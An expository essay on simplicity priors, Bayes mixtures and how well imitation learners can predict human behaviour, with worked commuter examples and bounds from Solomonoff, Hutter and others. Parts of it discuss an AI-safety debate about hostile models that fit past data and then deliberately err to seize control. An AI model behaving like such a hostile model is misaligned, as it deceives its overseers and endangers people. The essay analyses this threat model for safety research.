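# Simplicity priors and how well imitation learners can predict human behaviour

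## Predicting human actions with a weighted set of models

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns to act by predicting what a person would do. The person is called the demonstrator, and the program is called the imitator. The imitator predicts the demonstrator's next action from a record of earlier ones, and it may then take that action itself. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the example of a travel agency employee who chooses by intuition what sort of restaurant to recommend to each of her fussy clients. An imitator that has watched her for long enough can make most of the recommendations in her place. A program that has learned to predict the next word from human writing is also an imitator, and its demonstrator is everyone who wrote the text.

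A record of past actions is never enough to determine the next one. A commuter who took the bus on each of the last five days may still walk tomorrow, and a program that predicts the bus again is relying on something it assumed before it saw the record. Both sides of a debate about whether imitators of humans are safe have largely taken for granted that an imitator must start by assuming that a great many complex accounts of people and their world are real possibilities. This may well be right, but it combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

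Such an account is called a "model", a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, given everything seen so far. "She takes the bus with probability 0.8, whatever happened before" is a complete but crude model of a commuter. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat "model", "hypothesis" and "environment" as words for the same thing, a probability distribution over what comes next, and they point out that the distribution need not have a meaningful process behind it.

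### Five days of a commuter

Suppose the commuter either takes the bus or walks each morning, and the record shows her choice and whether it was raining. The imitator has three models of her. Every day, the coin model gives the bus a probability of 0.5 and the habit model gives it 0.8. The rain model gives it 0.9 on wet mornings and 0.1 on dry ones.

Each model starts with a prior weight, which is its probability before any data. Suppose the coin model has a weight of 0.64, the habit model 0.32 and the rain model only 0.04. That week, she takes the bus on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday, when it rains, and walks on Wednesday and Friday, when it is dry.

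The coin model assigned this week's record a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. The habit model assigned it 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 0.020. The rain model assigned 0.9 to each day's outcome, so its probability for the whole record was 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to calculate each model's posterior weight, which is its share of belief after the data. Each model's prior weight is multiplied by the probability it assigned to the record, then divided by the sum of these products so that the posterior weights add up to 1.

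| Model | Prior weight | Probability given to the five days | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.64 | 0.0313 | 0.0200 | 0.40 |
| Habit | 0.32 | 0.0205 | 0.0066 | 0.13 |
| Rain | 0.04 | 0.5905 | 0.0236 | 0.47 |

One week has taken the rain model from 4% to 47%. A second week just like it would take it to 95%.

It is now Monday again, and wet. A Bayes mixture averages the predictions of all the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so the probability of the bus is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.13 × 0.8 + 0.47 × 0.9, or about 0.73. (On a dry Monday the same sum gives 0.35.) A single-best predictor uses only the model with the highest posterior weight. Here that is the rain model, by a small margin, so the predicted probability is 0.9. The mixture doesn't select a model, and Rathmanner and Hutter stress that a predictor can do well without first identifying the true one.

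Log loss, the usual measure of how well a prediction did, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. If the commuter takes the bus on that wet Monday, the loss is 0.15 bits for the single-best predictor and 0.46 for the mixture. If she walks, the losses are 3.3 and 1.9 bits respectively. Over the five days in the table, the total loss is 0.76 bits for the rain model, 5 for the coin model and 4.3 for the mixture. If the rain model is true, the mixture's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of the true model, is about 3.6 bits. This excess arises because the mixture started with most of its weight on other models. A second identical week would add just one more bit, and the excess can never pass log₂(1/0.04), about 4.6 bits, however long the record grows.

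### Where the prior weights come from

The weights of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 come from a simplicity prior, which halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description length. The description length is the number of bits needed to write the model down in some fixed language. Suppose the habit model takes one bit more than the coin model, because its description has to include a number other than one half, and the rain model takes four bits more than the coin model, because its description needs the weather and two probabilities. The weights of the coin, habit and rain models are then in the ratio 16 to 8 to 1, and dividing these numbers by their sum, 25, gives the figures above.

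Researchers have carried out the same calculation on a larger scale. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) lists 177,591 small programs and weights them by length. The program "output 1 for ever" has a description length of 3.58 bits and a prior weight of about 0.10. (Two to the power −3.58 is 0.083; the difference presumably comes from rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1.)

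The Solomonoff prior takes this to its limit. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and it is the simplicity prior over all computer programs. Write the commuter's record as a string x, with 1 for the bus and 0 for walking. In the form that *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives, the prior probability of the record is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is then P(x1) divided by P(x). A short program that prints the commuter's record counts for a lot, and a program that merely contains the record as a list counts for very little once the record is long.

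No computer can evaluate this sum exactly. Computable predictors also face a deeper obstacle, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, traces to an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose a commuter runs the imitator's program every morning and takes whichever of two routes it gave the lower probability. If the program is computable, so is her behaviour, and an imitator that could learn every computable pattern would have to learn hers. But it never gives her actual choice a probability above one half. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, and every imitator that anyone can build will fail to learn some demonstrators' behaviour.

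The choice of language is a smaller problem, though it recurs throughout the debate. Whether a model of human behaviour counts as simple or complex can depend on the language used to describe it. In a language with a one-symbol word for "if it is raining", the rain model might be as short as the habit model. Cohen and colleagues concede that they see no clear criteria for choosing a language. This is expected on a mainstream view that Sterkenburg sets out, in which a prior expresses the assumptions a learner brings to the data, those assumptions suit some circumstances and fail in others, and no prior is universal.

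### The three steps both sides grant

How much an imitator must assume became a pressing question because of an argument about human extinction. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, AI Magazine) argues that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very bad imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. Most of the paper answers six arguments to the contrary. One goes back to a 2016 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to Cohen and Hutter, he considers this argument possibly rather than likely correct for the systems people will end up building.

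Their reconstruction of his argument opens with three steps, which in paraphrase run as follows:

1. Learning to imitate people means learning to predict which actions a person would take.
2. To predict a complex world well, a learner must give many complex models of that world some plausibility before it sees the data, though "not necessarily through explicit enumeration".
3. Good predictors concentrate on the models that retrodict, meaning those that give high probability to what the record already contains.

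The argument then moves to hostile models, which fit all the past data and then err on purpose to serve some goal. Cohen and Hutter write that they disagree with Christiano over the phrase "some of these accurate models" in the fourth step, meaning how many of the accurate models are hostile and how plausible those are beforehand. They do not dispute the first three steps, but they do not argue for or against the second, and their wording of the steps condenses a longer essay.

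The third step is close to being a restatement of Bayes' rule. The rain model gained weight in the table because it gave the week a high probability, and any predictor that updates by Bayes' rule will move the same way. (Two models that agree about the whole record gain equally, and then only their prior weights separate them.)

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) distinguishes training a system to imitate humans from training one to predict them. On its account, there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to have abilities beyond those of the people it learned from. A predictor of humans might produce something that no person in its data could have produced, because it might predict that people who could produce it will exist under some condition. In this report's terms, both systems make predictions. The imitator predicts what a demonstrator does next in circumstances much like the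 recorded ones, while the other system predicts what people would do in a world that has changed, a task for which a model of that world is far more useful.

### Weights without a list

The phrase about enumeration in the second step addresses the question of in what sense a neural network could "consider" models at all. The imitator in the commuter example had a list of three models and updated each by hand. A neural network is not given such a list, and nobody could write one out for the Solomonoff prior, which covers infinitely many programs.

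*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes how to train a network to make the same predictions as a Bayes mixture. For each training sequence, a model is drawn at random, with probability equal to its prior weight, and generates the sequence. The network is trained to predict these sequences symbol by symbol with the lowest average log loss. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss is exactly the Bayes mixture with those prior weights, so a network that is flexible enough and trained well enough will make the mixture's predictions.

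The commuter example shows why. Suppose we train a network on the weeks of a million imaginary commuters, of whom 64% follow the coin model, 32% the habit model and 4% the rain model. We then give it the week in the table, followed by a wet Monday. Among the imaginary commuters who had that same week and then a wet Monday, about 73% take the bus. The network therefore does best on average by answering 0.73, which matches the table. It doesn't need to store posterior weights, because the proportions of commuters in its training data already match the prior weights.

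This gives the second step a testable meaning. Saying that a model is plausible beforehand to a trained imitator means that the imitator predicts as a mixture would if that model had a certain prior weight. Unlike in the imaginary case, nobody chose the weights for a network trained on real human writing, so finding them takes experiments.

### Four claims inside the second step

The second step is the one that carries the load, and it makes four claims:

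1. The true model of the demonstrator must have some prior weight.
2. That weight must be substantial.
3. Many models must have such weight, and not only the true one.
4. They must be world models, which get their predictions by describing the world in which the demonstrator acts, and not only models of the pattern in the person's behaviour.

The claim that the true model needs some weight follows from the arithmetic, at least for a learner that updates by Bayes' rule. If the rain model has a prior weight of zero, its product in the table is zero every week. If the commuter keeps following the weather, the coin model ends up with most of the remaining weight, and the imitator loses about one bit a day, compared with 0.15 for the rain model. A setting where the true model has positive weight is called "realizable". Cohen and colleagues assume realizability throughout their proofs, but they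 admit that it is out of reach in many settings, since any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. Imitators of real people may therefore never strictly meet this requirement. In practice they presumably need a model that is close enough, but the proofs don't establish how close that is.

How much weight counts as substantial depends on the kind of learner. Each day the commuter follows the weather multiplies the rain model's weight relative to the coin model by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Starting from 4%, the rain model overtakes the coin model on the fifth day. Starting from one in a million, it would do so on the 23rd. Cutting the prior weight 40,000-fold delays this by only 18 days, so the rain model hardly needs a substantial prior weight for this imitator to learn it.

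That holds for an exact Bayes mixture, though, and trained networks only approximate one. Li and Teng show that if a network's total log loss exceeds the mixture's by a small amount η on average, its error on a model with prior weight w can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to η/w, whereas the exact mixture's error grows only with log(1/w). For a prior weight of one in a million and an η of a thousandth of a bit, η/w is 1,000 and log(1/w) is about 20. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues design is also sensitive to low prior weight, but for a different reason. It considers only models whose posterior weight exceeds a threshold, which its designers should set a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight. They therefore have to estimate that prior weight in advance, and the paper gives no general guidance on how to do so.

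Many models need prior weight because only one is true and nobody knows beforehand which. But prior weights must sum to 1, so a million models cannot all have more than a millionth each. Rathmanner and Hutter want the class to include every hypothesis that might be true, however unlikely, but they also warn that each needless addition takes weight away from the relevant ones. A learner that needs many models, each with substantial weight, therefore has a harder task than the second step suggests.

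A large set of models also need not contain complex ones. In the travel agency example, each model is a simple table of twelve probabilities, each of which can take one of three values. This makes 531,441 models, so with equal weights each would start at about two in a million. The count also depends on whether one counts programs or distinct behaviours. The 177,591 programs in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* fall into only 3,945 groups that behave differently over 40 symbols. An imitator that spreads its weight over an enormous number of programs may therefore be choosing among far fewer predictions.

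The remaining models are world models, for which the evidence is hardest to interpret. The rain model takes the weather from the record and doesn't model where it comes from, so it is not a world model. A world model of the commuter would describe the clouds, the streets, the bus company and the commuter herself, and would derive "bus" or "walk" from that description. Cohen and colleagues remark in passing that "imitation learners don't have to learn the dynamics of the environment". The environment supplies the next morning's weather, so the imitator has to predict only what the commuter does in response.

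But people respond to what goes on around them. If the bus drivers go on strike for the first time in ten years, the commuter walks in the rain, and a model built from her habits alone gives that a probability of 0.1. In reply to another of the six arguments, Cohen and Hutter assume that whatever directs an advanced imitator's predictions must understand the outside world, since the humans it imitates are part of that world. The two remarks are compatible, because an imitator that doesn't have to predict the weather can still predict people better if it has a good model of strikes. Neither paper tries to measure how much better, or whether a long enough record of behaviour could make up the difference.

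The argument about extinction depends heavily on that measurement. The hostile models in Christiano's argument are unusual world models, each describing a world whose intelligent inhabitants choose what the imitator sees. Models like the coin, the habit and the rain cannot contain inhabitants. If such models were enough to predict people well, an imitator could do so without giving any weight to world models, and the argument would fail at its second step.

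## Theorems that link prior weight to prediction error

The first three of the four claims concern amounts of prior weight, about which mathematicians have proved a good deal. The central result is that a true model's prior weight limits how much more total loss a Bayes mixture can ever incur than the model itself. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1978, and the proof takes three lines.

### Solomonoff's bound

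Write q(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to a whole record x, and μ(x) for the probability that the true model gives to it. The mixture's probability is a weighted sum over all its models ν,

q(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

and no term in this sum is negative. Dropping every term except the true model's can therefore only make it smaller:

q(x) ≥ w · μ(x),

where w is the true model's prior weight. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

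−log₂ q(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss. A predictor's probabilities for successive actions multiply to give its probability for the whole record, so its losses on single days add up to its loss on the record. The right side is the true model's total loss plus a constant, so the mixture's excess loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits on a record of any length. The commuter's ceiling of 4.6 bits came from this bound.

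Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, writes the limit as ln(1/w), which is the same quantity in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of them). He also limits how much the mixture's probabilities can differ from the true ones, as measured by the squared Hellinger distance. This is the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities, added up over the possible actions. It is 0 when two predictions agree and 2 when each rules out everything the other allows. The expected total distance over all time is at most ln(1/w), and the chance that the total exceeds this limit by 20 or more is below one in 20,000. Because the total is finite, the distances must shrink towards zero, so the mixture's predictions converge on the true probabilities.

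Suppose the shortest description of a demonstrator takes 1,000 bits. A simplicity prior gives the true model a weight of only 2^−1000, but the mixture's total excess loss is still at most 1,000 bits. Over a million binary actions, such as taking the bus or walking, that averages at most 0.001 bits per action. The bound is uninformative over the first thousand actions, because an imitator that always gives both options a probability of one half loses one bit per action and so also stays within 1,000 bits without learning anything.

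If the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that her circumstances fully determine her actions, the bound also limits how often the mixture gives a probability below one half to what she actually does. Each time this happens, the mixture loses more than one bit, so it must happen fewer than 1,000 times, however long the record grows. The bound does not determine when these cases occur, and some may come late.

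A thousand bits is only 125 characters of plain text, too few to describe a person. With a million bits, the length of a novella, the theorem guarantees nothing about the first million binary actions.

### From good prediction back to weight

In the theorems so far, prior weight implies good prediction. The second step of Christiano's argument is that a good predictor *must* give complex models some plausibility, which requires the converse.

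A deterministic demonstrator's recorded actions form a sequence x, and a predictor assigns that sequence probability q(x). The predictor can be of any kind, such as a neural network, a lookup table or a person guessing. If its total loss on x is at most r bits, then −log₂ q(x) ≤ r, so q(x) ≥ 2^−r. We can therefore split the predictor's probability into two parts. The first part gives a share of 2^−r to a model that predicts x with certainty. The second part is what remains, which is q(x) − 2^−r for x and q(y) for every other possible record y. None of these numbers is negative, so after rescaling they also form a probability distribution. The predictor therefore behaves exactly like a Bayes mixture of two models, one of which is the true demonstrator with a prior weight of 2^−r, even if it wasn't designed as a Bayes mixture.

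The same reasoning limits how many demonstrators one predictor can predict well. If N deterministic demonstrators would produce N different records, the probabilities the predictor gives those records can't add up to more than 1, so at least one record gets 1/N or less. The predictor loses at least log₂ N bits on that demonstrator, which is about 20 bits when N is a million.

Fewer than one in 1,024 of the N demonstrators can have records to which the predictor assigns a probability above 1,024/N, so its loss is at least log₂ N minus 10 bits on nearly all of them. For 2^1000 demonstrators, that is at least 990 bits. Hutter uses a counting argument of this kind to conclude that, for most demonstrators, a number of errors proportional to description length is unavoidable.

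This holds however the predictor is designed. A program that predicts a deterministic demonstrator well behaves as though it had given her some prior weight, and a program that would predict any of many such demonstrators well behaves as though it had given weight to them all. But in the proof, weight belongs to sequences of actions, so a simple rule about rain and a full world model count as one model if they produce the same bus rides. Good prediction therefore shows that a predictor has given weight to the behaviour, but not that it has given weight to any world model that would produce it.

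### When the demonstrator acts partly at random

People are not deterministic, or at least an imitator never sees everything that determines what they do. If a commuter who follows the rain model takes the unexpected option one day in ten, even a predictor that uses the correct probabilities has an average log loss of 0.47 bits a day. Solomonoff's bound still applies unchanged, because it limits only the loss beyond this unavoidable amount.

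The guarantee is somewhat weaker when the imitator has to make a single guess for each action. Suppose the best possible guesser, which knows the true model, would be wrong 100,000 times in a million actions. Under Hutter's bounds, a mixture that gives the true model a weight of 2^−1000 could be wrong up to about 125,000 times. The extra errors can outnumber the bits in the model's description because, when two actions are almost equally likely, the imitator can easily guess the wrong one, and the mistake adds very little log loss.

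The converse changes more. A predictor whose expected excess loss is r bits must have given a fair share of probability to the likelier records that the demonstrator might produce, but not necessarily to every one. At least half the time, its excess loss is no more than roughly 2r + 1 bits. More importantly, having N different demonstrators no longer forces a loss of log₂ N bits. Suppose a thousand commuters ignore the weather and take the bus with probabilities that range from 0.800 to 0.801. A program that always gives the bus a probability of 0.8 would need about 600 years of daily predictions to lose a single bit on any of them. One model is enough for all thousand because no record of realistic length could show which commuter had produced it.

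In general, the average excess loss over N equally likely demonstrators is at least the information the record carries about which one produced it. This lower bound is log₂ N bits when the record identifies the demonstrator with certainty, and almost zero for the thousand commuters. So the number of models a predictor needs depends on how many kinds of people the record can distinguish, which may be far smaller than the number of people.

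This also explains what happens when a model has an adjustable number, such as an unknown probability of taking the bus. There are then infinitely many possible demonstrators, and if the prior spreads evenly over them, no single one has positive weight. Hutter shows that the total excess loss then grows without limit, but only by about half a bit per adjustable number each time the record doubles in length. After n mornings an imitator can estimate the probability to within about 1/√n, so it can distinguish about √n values, and the logarithm of √n is half the logarithm of n. For a rain model with two unknown probabilities, one for wet days and one for dry, the total excess loss therefore grows by about one bit with every doubling.

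### Complex models under a simplicity prior

This can seem to conflict with a preference for simple models, because prediction may require many complex models to be plausible, while a simplicity prior gives each of them almost no weight.

The conflict comes from the word "plausible". Prior weights sum to 1, so if each of the 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits described a different model, their average weight could not exceed 2^−1000 under *any* prior. Whether a model's weight w is substantial depends on how log₂(1/w) compares with the number of bits the model saves over its simpler rivals in predicting the available record. A model that takes 1,000 more bits to describe than its rival, but saves 0.1 bits per action, overtakes it after 10,000 actions. If it saves only 0.001 bits per action, it needs a million actions. On a record much shorter than that, its prior weight is effectively zero.

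Understood this way, the second step is compatible with a strong preference for simplicity. It is also weaker than it first appears, because whether it is true depends on how long the record is and how much better the complex models predict.

A different prior could favour humans, but Hutter shows that a prior that a short program can compute gives no demonstrator much more weight than the simplicity prior does. A prior that raised every human model from 2^−1000 to 2^−500 would need a description of about 500 bits, perhaps a compact account of what people have in common, so the bits would move from the model into the prior. The result holds only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. Hutter considers a constant of 100 reasonable, and "maybe even" 2^30 (about a billion). A constant of a billion bits would outweigh anything an imitator could learn from one person's life,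 so the result concerns the very long run.

Solomonoff's bound on the imitator's prediction error can be lowered by counting every model that makes the same predictions as the true one. The proof keeps only the true model's term, but it could keep the terms for all these models, and the bound would then depend on their combined prior weight. If a demonstrator's behaviour has a thousand different descriptions of roughly equal length, the bound falls by about 10 bits.

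### Predicting with one model only

Averaging over a vast set of models is expensive, and most practical learners settle on one. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, point out that fitting a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, and then predicting with the result, approximates a search for the single model with the highest posterior weight. (A network chosen in this way may still predict as a mixture would, as in Li and Teng's training scheme. The choice is then between networks, each of which may do its own averaging.)

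They prove a much weaker guarantee for the single-best predictor than for the Bayes mixture. They measure error as the squared difference between predicted and true probabilities, summed over actions and time. The expected total is at most ln(1/w) for the Bayes mixture and 21/w for the single-best predictor. For the 1,000-bit demonstrator, these limits are about 693 and a 303-digit number, respectively.

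With deterministic models, the 1/w comes from a counting argument, where w is the true model's prior weight. The single-best predictor always uses the model with the largest prior weight among those consistent with the data so far. The true model is always consistent, so every model the predictor uses has a weight of at least w. Since the weights sum to 1, there are at most 1/w such models. Each error eliminates the model in use, and the true model never errs, so the predictor makes at most 1/w − 1 errors.

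An example adapted from Poland and Hutter shows that the error can be this large. Suppose the commuter takes the bus every day, and the imitator has 1,024 models of her, all with the same prior weight. The true model predicts the bus every day. Each of the other 1,023 predicts that she will walk on one day and take the bus on all the others, and the walking day is different for each model. Every morning from day 1 to day 1,023, exactly one false model is wrong and drops out.

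| Day | Models left that morning | Mixture's probability for the bus | Loss that day (bits) | Total loss so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 512 | 513 | 0.998 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 5.4 |
| 1,022 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 9 |
| 1,023 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 10 |

The mixture loses exactly 10 bits, which is log₂ 1,024, and then never loses anything again. On almost every morning the surviving models outvote the one that is about to fail. (Half of the loss comes in the last month, when few voters are left.)

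The single-best predictor follows one model instead of taking a vote. All surviving models are tied, and if it chooses the one whose exceptional day has arrived, it predicts walking with certainty and is wrong. In the worst case, it makes this error 1,023 mornings in a row. Choosing at random among the tied models would reduce the expected number of errors to about 6.5. Even without ties, the predictor would make all 1,023 errors if each false model had very slightly more weight than the one that fails after it, and the true model had the least. Poland and Hutter also study a more careful variant, which finds the best model separately for each possible next action and compares them. However it breaks ties, this variant gives the bus a probability of one half on all 1,023 days, and so loses 1,023 bits.

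A simplicity prior would help the imitator in this example, because "the bus every day" is shorter than "the bus every day except the 700th". It would hurt the imitator if the demonstrator's true model were longer than a great many rival models that fail one at a time. Hostile models would be rivals of this kind.

### Why repetition helps

The single-best predictor usually does better than its worst case. But even when the demonstrator only tosses a fair coin, Poland and Hutter can find a set of a million and one equally weighted coins for which the single-best predictor's total squared error is at least 11,900, while the mixture's is at most 14. Most of this error, though, consists of tiny deviations spread over a record longer than anyone could collect, because the false coins' probabilities of heads are so close to one half. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter,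 2006), a follow-up on this simplest case, shows that mild conditions on the prior weights bring the single-best predictor's total error close to the mixture's.

Coin tosses don't cause this problem because every toss tests every model in the same way. The 1,024 models caused trouble because each one predicted perfectly until its own particular day. Recent theory on imitation learning mostly rules out this possibility by assuming that the demonstrator repeats the same kind of task, starting afresh each time.

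Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse an imitator that watches n such episodes of H actions each. It has a finite class of policies, where a policy is a model that gives a probability to each action in each situation, and it picks the one with the lowest total log loss. This is the single-best predictor with equal prior weights, so w is 1 divided by the size of the class. Yet the error they prove depends on the logarithm of the class size. With probability 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's whole episodes and the demonstrator's is at most

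2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. A policy that would go wrong in a noticeable share of episodes goes wrong at that rate from the start, so a moderate number of episodes exposes it.

How reassuring this is depends on the demonstrator. A travel agent's recommendations may come close to independent repetitions of one task, but a rare event such as the first bus strike in ten years does not. A model that is wrong only about strikes would appear perfect for those ten years.

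When an imitator acts, its errors can compound, because a small error can take it into a situation the demonstrator never met, where it errs again. Earlier analyses allowed for this by multiplying the error by the episode length, H. Foster and colleagues avoid this factor by comparing whole episodes. For a deterministic demonstrator, the chance that the two disagree somewhere in an episode is the same whichever of them is in control. The imitator's shortfall in reward is then at most 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n, where R is the largest total reward that an episode can bring, and this bound doesn't depend on H. For a class of 2^1000 policies and 100,000 episodes, the shortfall is at most 5.6% of the maximum reward, with 99% confidence. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make imitation worse.

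The result requires that the demonstrator's own policy be in the class and that one set of rules govern all the steps of an episode, because a policy with separate rules for each step takes H times as many bits to describe. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Foster and colleagues prove that neither rate can be improved in general, even for an imitator that can query the demonstrator during training.

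### When no model is true

That last condition almost certainly fails for people, but part of Solomonoff's argument holds without it. The inequality q(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x) holds for every model ν in the mixture, true or false, so the mixture's total loss is at most that of any model in the set plus log₂(1/w) for that model. The imitator therefore does nearly as well as the best model it has, but it can't make up the difference between that model and the demonstrator.

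If the commuter example includes only the coin and habit models, and half of all mornings are wet, the coin model is the best available. Not knowing this in advance adds at most 0.6 bits to the mixture's total loss. The lack of a rain model adds 0.53 bits every day, or about 1,900 bits in ten years. A long record therefore makes the fixed loss from a low prior weight negligible, but it does not reduce the average daily loss from a missing model.

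A more complex model of a person takes more bits to describe but can lose fewer bits per action. In an invented example, a crude model takes 1,000 bits to describe and loses 0.01 bits per action more than the truth, while a detailed one takes a million bits and loses only 0.001. The limit on the imitator's total excess loss over n actions is 1,000 + 0.01n bits through the crude model and 1,000,000 + 0.001n through the detailed one. The crude model gives the better guarantee until n reaches about 111 million. No record of one travel agent will ever be that long, but the trillions of words used to train language models are far longer. Whether good prediction requires complex models therefore depends partly on how much data the imitator has. A mixture that contains both models gets whichever limit is lower, so including the detailed one is safe, though unnecessary on a short record.

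The guarantee relative to the best model holds for log loss, but not for every other measure of success. In classification, a learner has to name the right category. Poland and Hutter cite a 2004 result by Peter Grünwald and John Langford that both the Bayes mixture and the single-best predictor can fail badly at this task if the true model is missing.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an imitator's policy class doesn't contain the demonstrator's policy, the policy it picks by log loss can have a larger error than the best policy in the class. The gap can be a factor that grows in proportion to the length H of the action sequence, however much data there is. Error here is the squared Hellinger distance between the policy's distribution over whole sequences and the demonstrator's.

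For example, suppose a deterministic demonstrator takes 1,000 actions per episode. Policy A predicts perfectly in 999 episodes out of 1,000. In the other one, it gives each correct action a probability of one half and loses 1,000 bits, which averages to one bit per episode across all 1,000. Policy B is slightly uncertain in every episode and loses 0.9 bits each time, so it has the lower log loss. But when the policies act on their own, A departs from the demonstrator in about 0.1% of episodes and B in 46%.

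Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that sums a separate loss for each action can avoid this growth in the worst case. They acknowledge that the mismatch in their worst case is exponentially small, so the result doesn't establish how large the factor gets with a mismatch of ordinary size. Another method, which scores whole sequences and caps the effect of any one of them, keeps the factor constant, but it requires a search over pairs of policies that is impractical for large classes. For a simplified kind of language model, they also show that no efficient algorithm can eliminate the growth unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false.

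This is a better reason to want rich models than Solomonoff's bound provides. A missing model causes a small, steady prediction loss when the imitator only predicts the next action and then sees the demonstrator's actual one. If the imitator has to act by itself for thousands of steps, the same missing model can spoil most of its actions.

### Learning what is correct instead of who is answering

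In every result so far, the error depends on how complex the demonstrator is. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes this dependence for learners that only have to give a correct answer. A mathematics question may have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation, and which one a student writes depends on many details about that student. A learner that needs only one correct solution can ignore those details and just has to know what makes a solution correct, which may be far simpler.

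They assume that the true rule for correctness belongs to a known class of |R| rules. In the basic case, the demonstrator always answers correctly and may choose among correct answers in any way. This assumption is never stronger than the usual one, that the demonstrator belongs to a known class. Each demonstrator defines a rule that counts as correct any answer the demonstrator might give, so any class of demonstrators can be turned into a class of rules that is no larger.

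The standard method, choosing the model that makes the demonstrations most probable, can fail badly here. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers and there are two candidate rules for which are correct. The true rule accepts 101 answers. The false rule accepts 100, only one of which is correct, and the demonstrator always gives that one. A learner that assumes demonstrators choose evenly among correct answers gives each demonstration a probability of 1/100 under the false rule and 1/101 under the true one. It therefore picks the false rule, answers evenly from that rule's list, and is wrong 99% of the time. More demonstrations only strengthen the evidence it calculates for the false rule. The mistake comes from assuming how people choose among correct answers, when the learner only needs to know which answers are correct.

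Taking a majority vote among the rules that fit all the demonstrations works eventually, but the learner may make up to |R| − 1 mistakes. It is never told that its own answer was wrong. It only sees a correct answer, which most of the rules that accepted its wrong answer may also accept. Joshi and colleagues fix this with a small change to the weights. After each demonstration, a rule that rejects the demonstrated answer has its weight set to zero, a rule that accepts it but rejects the learner's own answer has its weight doubled, and all other weights stay the same.

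The proof resembles Solomonoff's. Because the learner always gives the answer with the most weight, each round removes at least as much weight as it adds, so the total never rises above its starting value of |R|. The true rule's weight starts at 1 and doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes it is 2^M. This can't exceed |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, while a majority vote makes at least 499,999 in the worst case. When demonstrators are sometimes wrong, a more general version of the method does nearly as well as they do, though it needs more data.

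A travel agency could use such a learner to recommend restaurants that its clients like, without modelling how its employee picks among the suitable ones. But Joshi and colleagues note that, under their assumption, the learner cannot match the demonstrator's own distribution of answers. Its answers would meet the demonstrator's standard but might not resemble anything she would have said, and Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are safe depends on that resemblance.

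## What fitting past actions settles, and what is left to the simplicity prior

One line of arithmetic shows how much an imitator learns from retrodiction, the third step of Christiano's argument. Call the ratio of two models' weights their odds. The sum that Bayes' rule divides by is the same for both models, so it cancels and leaves

posterior odds of A over B = prior odds × (probability A gave to the record ÷ probability B gave to it).

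With a simplicity prior, taking logarithms turns this into a subtraction. If model A takes k more bits to describe than model B but saves g bits of log loss per action, then after n actions it leads by gn − k bits, and every bit doubles the odds. Suppose A is 100 bits longer and saves 0.1 bits per action. It starts 2^100 to 1 behind, draws level after about 1,000 actions, and after 1,100 it leads by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to 1. (If the demonstrator acts partly at random, luck moves the crossing point. For two models with fairly similar predictions, it would typically move by about 170 actions either way.)

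A long enough record of past actions outweighs any fixed preference for short models, provided the longer model keeps predicting better. If it stops predicting better, more data adds no further evidence for the longer model.

### Models written after the fact

A model can retrodict the commuter's last 1,000 choices perfectly simply by listing them. It gives the record a probability of 1, which saves 1,000 bits compared with the coin model, but the list takes about 1,000 bits to write down. The two models' totals are therefore roughly equal, and the list doesn't help predict choice 1,001.

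A short model that fits a long record is much stronger evidence of a real pattern. Suppose the commuter's 1,000 choices were tosses of a fair coin. There are fewer than 2^101 models of at most 100 bits, and each would match all the tosses with probability 2^−1000, so the chance that any of them matches is below 2^−899. If a 100-bit model matches all 1,000 choices, it has almost certainly captured a real pattern in them, but the match doesn't show whether that pattern will continue.

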